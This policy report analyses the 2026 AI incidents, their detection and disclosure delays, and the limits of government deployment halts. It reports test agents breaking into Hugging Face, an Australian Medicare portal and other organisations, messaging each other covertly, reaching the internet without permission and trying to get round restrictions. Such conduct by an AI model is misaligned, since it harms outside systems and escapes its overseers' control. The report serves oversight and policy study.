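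The objection about China is harder to answer. American law would not bind Chinese developers, who release new open-weight flagships nearly every month. Hot Air cites an index on which Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a Chinese research paper that sets out a path to recursive self-improvement. China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The column concludes that a slowdown would only hold back American companies.

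Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to restrain China, chiefly export controls, and enough of a lead to allow some caution. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as putting the lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that. If each 60-to-90-day wait shortened the lead by its full length, two to six waits would eliminate it, though the real loss should be smaller. The November chip rule might recover some of the time. If Commerce enforces it well enough to stop half of the rentals, the delay that ChinaTalk expects for Chinese compute would equal about two such waits.

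## How quickly the AI incidents of 2026 were detected, disclosed and acted on

A government can switch off a model within hours and still act too late if it learns of the danger months later. In June the Commerce Department learned quickly because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and reported it. The incidents that AI companies disclosed from July on were harder for officials to detect because the developers held most of the evidence in their own logs. In these incidents, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into outside computer systems, usually while a developer was testing them.

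### Five incidents and their dates

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had got into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said the models responsible were its own. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had been taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards and had broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

This led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest breach to April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and suspended all its cyber evaluations that day. It had found all three cases by 24 July and told the organisations on 27 July. It published its findings on 30 July (Fortune, 2026).

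Google disclosed only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident, during a hacking exercise that began on 25 July and gave several companies' models open internet access. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found that no harm resulted, partly because a volunteer maintainer of one targeted project rejected a malicious change to its code.

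In the fifth case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra). Australians learned of it on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it at a press conference in New York, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports.

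| Incident | Date | Tester knew | Government knew | Public knew | First company measure | First government measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Email to the portal's operator, 10 September | Portal taken offline, 15 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July, without OpenAI's name; 21 July with it | Test runs stopped from 19 July | Alabama subpoena, late August |
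| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 23 to 24 July | By 30 July | 30 July | Cyber evaluations suspended, 23 July | None known |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Not published | By 18 September | 18 September | None known | None known |
| British test runs (AISI) | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | 28 July | 4 August | OpenAI review of outside testing, announced 4 August | Runs stopped within an hour, 28 July |

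A date marked "by" is the latest possible date. Companies may have told officials privately before they told the public, but they have published no dates that would confirm this. The British row is unusual because the tester was itself a government body.

The cases above have the best dates, but there were many more. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has told over 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had broken into another company during a test. Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* describes failed attacks by OpenAI's agents in late May on a University of New Mexico digital library and on Data USA, a site that presents federal statistics. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, identified both incidents. OpenAI's agents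 were therefore attacking outside systems more than six weeks before they reached Hugging Face.

### How long each stage took

The next table gives the number of days between these dates. The Anthropic column starts with the earliest of its three breaches. Where a source gives only the month, the range covers that month's first and last days.

| Stage | Medicare | Hugging Face | Anthropic | Google | AISI | Median |
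|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of incident to discovery by the tester | 54 | 9 | 85 to 114 | Unknown | 3 | About 32 |
| Discovery to public disclosure | 43 | 1 | 6 | Unknown | 7 | 6 or 7 |
| Start of incident to public disclosure | 97 | 10 | 91 to 120 | 110 to 140 | 10 | 91 to 97 |

The typical incident became public about three months after it started. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off less than seven hours after Commerce's letter arrived. If officials had needed to intervene in these cases, nearly all of the delay would have come from finding out about the incident rather than from issuing an order.

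Most of the delay came before the testers discovered the incidents. Anthropic took at least 85 days to find the first of its breaches and six to publish all three. The median time from discovery to disclosure is fairly reliable, since it stays at six or seven days whatever Google's missing figure is. The median time to discovery is much less certain. It is the midpoint between 9 and 54 days, and Google's figure could move it anywhere in that range.

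There is no useful median for the time between discovery and notice to a government, because only the Medicare case has both dates. OpenAI took at least 29 days to give notice in that case. The time from notice to a government measure is known only for Medicare, where it was five days, and for AISI, which took about an hour.

All these medians are probably too short because the table leaves out incidents that nobody has found, just as a list of only the disasters that led to a statute makes legislatures look quick. Hugging Face's security staff noticed their intruder themselves, and their discovery led indirectly to most of the others. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models, which led Anthropic to check its tests, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach when it reviewed its records. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare,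 might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not emailed it.

AISI discovered its incident fastest because its security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, while the test was still running. Its staff ended all the runs within an hour. By then the agents had been misbehaving for up to three days, because the monitoring covered AISI's systems in general and was not designed to watch what agents did in a test.

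AISI also began the exercise four days after OpenAI's disclosure and two days after Anthropic had suspended its own cyber evaluations. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, as it had with weaker models, so they did not escape. It concedes that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This was a small lag, but it occurred inside one of the most expert government bodies in the field, with no statute or rulemaking involved.

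### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI's nine days are counted from the attack on Hugging Face, but people at the company had seen signs of trouble well before that. The figure therefore makes OpenAI look quicker than it was.

The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) starts on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a message for other agents, although they were supposed to be working separately. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed both the messaging and the internet access at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the agents' messages and decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

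OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The managers who handled it did not know what the other team had seen in May. They treated it as an ordinary security problem, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. Agents regained access to the internet on 8 July, the day the rebuilt service was ready, and broke into Hugging Face three days later.

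If late May is taken as the starting point, OpenAI detected the behaviour more than six weeks before the attack but took about eight weeks to understand what it meant. The FAA was similarly slow to reach a conclusion in the time between the two 737 MAX crashes. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its review also found that agents had increasingly tried to get round their restrictions during one of the training runs that produced the unreleased model, and that evidence was in its logs before the hacking test began.

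Government officials at CAISI were examining GPT-5.6 between 26 June and 9 July, with OpenAI's engineers on hand. The 27 June alert concerned other models, and OpenAI's 16-entry timeline includes no mention of telling a government. The attack on Hugging Face began two days after GPT-5.6's general release, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

A legal duty to report harm would not have helped here, because OpenAI did not yet know of any harm to outsiders. A duty to report failures of control, which the pending FRONTIER Act includes, might have brought the matter to Commerce in late May or June. It is unclear whether officials would have interpreted the signs better than OpenAI's staff did, but they would have been able to compare reports from several companies. By the end of May, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all targeted outside systems, and nobody had yet connected the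 cases.

### What happened to the warning in Canberra

The Medicare case is the only one of the five for which internal government documents are public. The responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November. The sequence below, in Australian time, comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date | Step | Days since the breach |
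|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by now | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email in its daily sweep of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, tell the signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
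| 17 September | Gallagher's advisers hear of it | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

Kwon flew to Sydney to apologise at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before speaking to those affected, and had since learned that it was better to warn them with partial information. Companies often want to establish the facts first, but waiting was dangerous here because the portal stayed online for at least 34 days after OpenAI knew that somebody could break into it, and another intruder could have found the same flaw.

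Services Australia took five days, including a weekend, to go from email to shutdown, which was reasonable for the problem it thought it had, a flaw in an ageing statistics site. Its staff rated the breach as low impact because the portal held statistics and they had found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. But the more important news was that an AI agent had broken into a government system without anyone telling it to. Australia's AI Safety Institute, whose work covers such incidents, heard nine days after the email, on the same day that a ministerial staffer asked whether anyone had told the institute.

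Part of the delay in telling the public over the last 14 days in the table was also the government's choice. Services Australia's head of cybersecurity wrote on 18 September that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement.

New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, though it does not require anyone to notify the Australian government. A similar deadline for notifying Australia, counted from 12 August, would have brought the email forward by 26 days, to 15 August. The other 57 of the 83 days would have remained, nearly all of them before OpenAI found the breach.

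In September OpenAI adopted a voluntary framework for disclosing such incidents. According to one of Gallagher's staff, who cited press coverage, OpenAI promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Counted from 12 August, those deadlines would have required it to publish the Medicare breach by 20 or 28 August, about four or five weeks before the breach was actually made public. But OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, and disclosure of the Medicare breach was delayed at that stage.

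Definitions of reportable incidents also cause delay. OpenAI had signed an EU code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. Its agents had filled a German wiki with their own material, and according to Reuters, the company's leaders knew for weeks before confirming it in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the incident fits neither category cleanly. The code's drafters could hardly have foreseen it, which is an argument for letting an agency update the list of what must be reported.

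OpenAI has become faster since. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told the October hearing the company now watches training runs in real time, and that this had let it warn the New South Wales government of another breach within 48 hours. This is thin evidence, because it is one case described by the company. If the case is typical, most of the 83 days came from habits and missing monitoring that a developer can change within weeks.

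Past incidents are still expensive to find. Information Age reports that, in the week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using around 7,000 specialised chips to search about 50 petabytes of records for misbehaviour. The search goes back to November 2025 and was due to take several more months, so some of the incidents that governments will have to consider in 2027 have probably already happened.

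### The companies' pauses

Developers took most of the early measures themselves. OpenAI began stopping the hacking test on 19 July, within hours of the alert that uncovered the attack. It cut researchers off from the unreleased model, delayed some of its largest training runs and held back its next flagship, Astra. In September it paused training of its most capable models, and on 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations on 23 July, a day before it finished identifying its breaches. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several developers, paused its evaluations after finding that a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular told it about the problem on 29 July.

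These pauses were as fast as Commerce's letter in June, and they covered tests and training runs that no outsider could see. The companies also gave something up by pausing, so the pauses were more than gestures. Their weakness is that each company decides for itself when to resume. OpenAI had already stopped and restarted once, in early July, when its managers were satisfied with the repairs, and the restarted tests led to the attack on Hugging Face. An outside inspector might have made the same mistake, but nobody outside the company had the chance to object. A rival that never paused would have faced no penalty.

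### Washington from July to December

Members of the House responded to the Hugging Face attack within days, with the AI Kill Switch Act. After that, progress was slow.

State governments used their existing powers. In the last week of August, about six and a half weeks after the attack began, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve its records. The subpoena was the earliest compulsory step any government took towards a developer in the five cases, though it only required OpenAI to hand over information.

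Congress had little time to act in mid-September, days after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, because most members were about to leave Washington until after the November elections. They also disagreed about whether Congress should intervene. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies did not need the government to tell them to slow down, and that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted "decisive congressional action immediately". The NPR report in NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* adds that Democrats seemed ready to wait because they expected to control at least one chamber in January.

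Waiting was a reasonable tactic for a party that expected to write a stronger law later. It also shows that a legislature's speed depends as much on the electoral calendar as on procedure. If the same attack had happened in February of an odd-numbered year, Congress would have had nearly two years left in its term.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord under which internal and external auditors would assess the safety of the companies' AI. Trump described the approach as self-policing, though the accord does not rule out later regulation. It came 70 days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. Its value depends on whether the auditors publish unfavourable findings and on what happens to a company that ignores them, since the law provides no penalty.

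In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. By early December Congress had passed no statute on frontier AI. Several bills and drafts were circulating, some with support from both parties, but an Associated Press report carried by WPXI found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Members had not settled whether the law should override state laws or whether the Senate needed a new committee on AI. The hearings that week were about Nvidia and the risk that advanced chips might reach China.

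There was pressure for a federal AI law. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, told the AP that she was more hopeful about a federal law than a year earlier, partly because several states had passed their own. She has an interest in sounding hopeful, but her point about the states is valid, since companies facing many different state laws have a reason to accept one national law.

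### Measured against the earlier disasters

By 4 December, 146 days had passed since the attack on Hugging Face began. The table shows when Congress would have to pass a statute to act as quickly as it did after some of the earlier disasters.

| Earlier case | Time from event to statute | Same interval counted from 11 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 69 days | 18 September 2026 |
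| Elixir Sulfanilamide | 8 months | March 2027 |
| Thalidomide | 10 months | May 2027 |
| Median of the nine disasters | 17 months | December 2027 |
| First Boeing 737 MAX crash | 26 months | September 2028 |

Congress has missed only the first of these dates. The 69th day fell on 18 September, the day Google disclosed its test breaches, when most members were leaving to campaign. Eight of the nine earlier cases also had no statute after 146 days, so the lack of one in early December is weak evidence that Congress has failed. Counting from 21 July, when the public learned that OpenAI's models were responsible, gives 136 days and leads to the same conclusion.

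It would be just as premature to say the response is on schedule, since some responses, like the one to the combustible dust explosions, run for years and then stop. The new Congress will have to start again in January, though it will have existing drafts to work from. The technology has also changed in the meantime. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows about 2.3-fold in 146 days, and at the recent rate the leading model changes about three times in that period.

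The incidents also did much less harm than the earlier disasters. The elixir killed more than 100 people, and the attacks of 2001 killed nearly 3,000. The agents took some private data and credentials from Hugging Face and a set of aggregate statistics from Medicare, and there are no reports that anyone was hurt. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Without deaths or large losses, Congress has less reason to hurry, but a statute passed in 2027 could still come before the first serious harm. Congress would then have acted early, and measuring its delay from July would be misleading.

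## What a deployment halt does not reach

The order against Fable 5 worked by cutting customers off from Anthropic's servers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face a month later were running inside an OpenAI test. If Commerce had ordered OpenAI that week to withdraw GPT-5.6 from the public, it would have cut off millions of users without stopping the attack. Even a fast halt does not reach a model that the developer itself is using, copies that the developer does not control, or a developer that answers to another government. Where a halt would work, officials may still hesitate because so many people rely on the model.

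### Use inside the company

Developers often have a working model for months before they have a product. Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic's own staff did not have to wait for the release, and a chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives separate dates for staff access to Claude Mythos Preview and for its release. In one internal test, Anthropic has each new model try to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026, according to unaudited Anthropic figures reported by Tom's Hardware.

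Internal use is dangerous partly because agents can break out of test environments, as several did in 2026. It also speeds up work on the next model, so capabilities can advance faster than the rules even while companies release nothing new.

METR's study of Anthropic is the best outside measurement of that speed-up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team got the factor of 1.9 by comparing the growth of benchmark scores since October 2025 with the earlier rate. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice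 as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. If the pace stayed at double, Anthropic would make as much progress during a 17-month wait for a statute as it used to make in 34 months.

It was harder to work out how much of this was due to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and rarely contributes on its own. The Indian Express notes that they claimed to be 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave these polls very little weight, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company equally faster.

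The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the factor of 1.9. Other reasonable choices of analysis give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and the factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that the index may underrate Anthropic's older models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The benchmarks also consist of tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But the estimate could prove too low if AI takes over more of the research.

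Anthropic's estimates were lower. In August it said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and admitted that its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, according to Benzinga (2026). In September it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document that accompanies the model, as thezvi recalls. In the card for Claude Haiku 5.5, it put the speed-up at 1.7 times.

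Anthropic and METR disagree less than these numbers suggest, because METR's doubling includes every cause of acceleration. If AI accounts for four-fifths of the increase, then AI alone raised the pace from 1 to about 1.8, which is still short of twice. (The comparison is rough, since Anthropic's engineers already had some help from AI before October 2025.)

METR nevertheless thinks that Anthropic's public report in August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff agree with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but think it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's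 previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with the sample size and wording of a survey of model use. METR could check both reports properly only because Anthropic gave it access.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the heavy redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair reason to keep the material from competitors but a poor one to keep it from the government. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would not require a new law.

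Very little law in force covers internal use. California's SB 53 comes closest, requiring large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models and to send summaries of their assessments to the state's emergency services office. It does not let any official stop that use. The EU AI Act's definition of general-purpose models excludes those used only for research and development before they go on the market. Commerce's letter in June covered Anthropic's foreign employees through a quirk of export law, but it did not stop American engineers from using Mythos 5.

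Federal law could reduce protection here, because the FRONTIER Act's override of state rules might extend to California's rules on internal use. Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to mostly set minimum standards that states can exceed.

One reply is that a developer can stop its own tests as quickly as it can stop serving customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in July, and Anthropic has since delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. Outsiders also cannot jailbreak a model they cannot access. On this view, the government lacks only legal authority, which the FRONTIER Act would partly supply. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block internal uses that pose an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

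Authority to stop internal use would solve only part of the problem, because such an order is hard to police. Tech Trenches objects that during the 14-day wait Anthropic decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities work. A government inspector would also struggle to tell them apart, because an engineer who studies why a model cheats on its training tasks may well end up with a more capable model. Evaluators who work inside the company and see its projects daily have a better chance of judging such cases than officials who read quarterly summaries.

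### Models that anyone can copy

A government can order the developer of an open-weight model to take down the download page, and order hosting sites and cloud companies in its jurisdiction to stop offering the model. But copies already downloaded keep working, and nobody has a complete list of who holds them. The FDA had sales records to follow when it searched for bottles of Elixir Sulfanilamide. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards with some further training.

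The best closed models are still ahead of the open-weight ones, so a halt on a closed model can hold back a new ability until an open model catches up. Epoch AI put that gap at about four months in 2026. Let *L* be the gap and *a* the time for which the ability has already been available when the halt begins. Then the halt denies the ability to attackers for at most

$$D = \max(0,\; L - a)$$

however long the order stays in force. If the government halts only one company's model, *L* is the time until a rival closed model catches up, for which the seven-week median lead is a rough guide.

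| Time the ability has been available when the halt begins | Denial if one company's model is halted | Denial if every closed model is halted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 46 days | 119 days |
| 1 month | 19 days | 92 days |
| 3 months | None | 31 days |
| 4 months or more | None | None |

Commerce acted three days after Fable 5 went on sale, but the typical AI incident of 2026 took about three months to become public. If a government learned of a dangerous ability that late, it could keep the ability from attackers for another month at most, and only by halting every closed model at once.

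These figures could be too high or too low, because four months is an average for general ability and the gap for a particular skill may be quite different. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about eight months to match GPT-5 on Epoch's index. But Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7 could already spot the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and if that is right, the June halt did not deny that ability to anyone. Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. This is much the same gap, since Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open models. If the gap is 12 months, an early halt on every closed American model could hold an ability back for most of a year. Amodei's estimate may be longer partly because he can see unreleased models that public rankings leave out.

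A halt may also lengthen the gap a little, since competitors cannot distil a model without querying it. Defenders could repair many systems in four months, but they need the strongest models to find the flaws, and in June they lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks along with everyone else. A halt that exempts verified defenders would use the time much better.

Theft can turn a closed model into something like an open one. If someone steals the weights, shutting down the public service cuts off honest customers but leaves the thief with a working copy. UNN reports that Anthropic says its current delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. The count doesn't show how serious they were, but halting deployment would not have stopped a thief from exploiting any that exposed the weights.

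### Developers in other countries

A government can usually halt a model worldwide only if the developer is based in its territory. Other governments can at most block the service within their own borders.

| Model | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, on the developer's servers | Can stop it worldwide | Can stop it in the EU | Little to stop, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there |
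| Chinese, on the developer's servers | Can try to block it at home and limit the developer's chips | Can stop it in the EU | Can stop it worldwide |
| Published weights, from anywhere | Can have downloads removed from American sites | Can have downloads removed from European sites | Can have downloads removed from Chinese sites |

Italy's data protection authority has acted against several foreign chatbots, including ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in January 2025. After the order against DeepSeek, Italians could still download its weights and run the model themselves.

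The division of powers works well for Washington as long as American companies lead. A dangerous new ability will probably appear first in a model that the Commerce Department can reach, and foreign models may lack it for the first few months. After that, a purely American halt mostly moves users to other suppliers. If an attacker used a Chinese open-weight model against an American hospital, the United States would have no service to switch off. American controls on computing power would affect the developer's later models.

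After a summit in September, Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, according to Axios. The channel could be valuable if an agent from one country broke into systems in the other, because either government would hear of it sooner than Australia heard about Medicare. But the governments announced only an exchange of information and did not commit to halting a model at the other's request.

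Diario TI reports that Amodei wants the United States and China to coordinate on safety while the United States keeps its chip controls and limits Chinese access to foreign data centres. Both policies make sense for Washington, but every new control gives Beijing less reason to cooperate. Amodei also thinks that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Officials who agree with him will be reluctant to keep a leading American model offline for long.

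### People who depend on the model

The more people use a model, the more disruption a halt causes on the first day, however dangerous the model turns out to be. Steptoe, a law firm, told its readers in June that the Fable 5 order might unsettle any firm that had built AI tools into its work. It advised them to let nothing critical depend on a single tool or model. It also warned that the order's logic, taken to the extreme, could force global firms to decide by citizenship which staff may use which tools.

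Reactions to the order did not follow party lines. Steptoe reports that Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, sided with the Trump administration and found it "very concerning" how far the models could get into government and banking systems. A group of security leaders led by Alex Stamos asked the government to lift the controls because they took the best models away from defenders. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the controls on foreigners inside the United States "just absurd".

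The June halt was an easy test because hardly anyone could have built much on a three-day-old model, and Anthropic's older models kept running. The restriction on GPT-5.6 was easier still because it came before the release. If officials found a dangerous flaw in every current Claude model after hospitals had come to rely on them for patient records and banks for fraud checks, they would have to weigh a possible attack against certain and immediate disruption. Collingridge's dilemma applies here too, since a halt is least disruptive in the first days after a release, when officials know least about the model.

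Hospitals and ministries in allied countries can also lose a model because of a decision in Washington that their governments had no part in. This gives those governments a reason to pay for alternatives, even somewhat worse ones.

Investors may add to the pressure against halts. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so a long halt would now hurt shareholders as well as customers. So far shareholders seem relaxed about delays. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced that the next model's training would start late. This is weak evidence, because index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, according to Tech Trenches.

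Dependence does not have to rule out a halt if people have a fallback. As a small example, Fable 5 sends blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so users lose some quality but keep the service. The AI Kill Switch Act would require finer controls, which should help officials who would not dare to switch off a whole system. Firms can also keep a second supplier ready, as Steptoe advises. But if that supplier is Chinese, or the backup is an open-weight model on the firm's own machines, the firm will keep working through the next American halt, and the halt will reach fewer people.

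### Which hazards a halt can stop

A fast halt is enough when the danger comes from outside users, passes through the developer's servers and involves something no other available model can do. If a chatbot leaks its users' data, shutting down the service ends the leak. A halt also works for a faulty update that gives dangerous medical advice, if the previous version is available to replace it. It can be enough for a new model that gives unusually good help with a biological weapon, but only in the model's first weeks, and only if officials learn of the problem in time and have a suitable legal power. For these hazards, it matters little that a statute would take 17 months.

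If open models will soon match a model's hacking skills, halting its deployment only postpones the danger. The benefit of the delay depends on how many systems defenders repair in the meantime, and a long halt that also denies defenders the model could leave everyone worse off.

A halt on public access does not stop agents that break out of a test, thieves who have the weights, or AI that speeds up the development of its own successors. To address these hazards, governments would need authority over training and internal use, strong protection for the weights, and people inside the companies who can see what is happening. No American official can yet order most of this, so it would still take the usual months or years to pass a statute and write its regulations.
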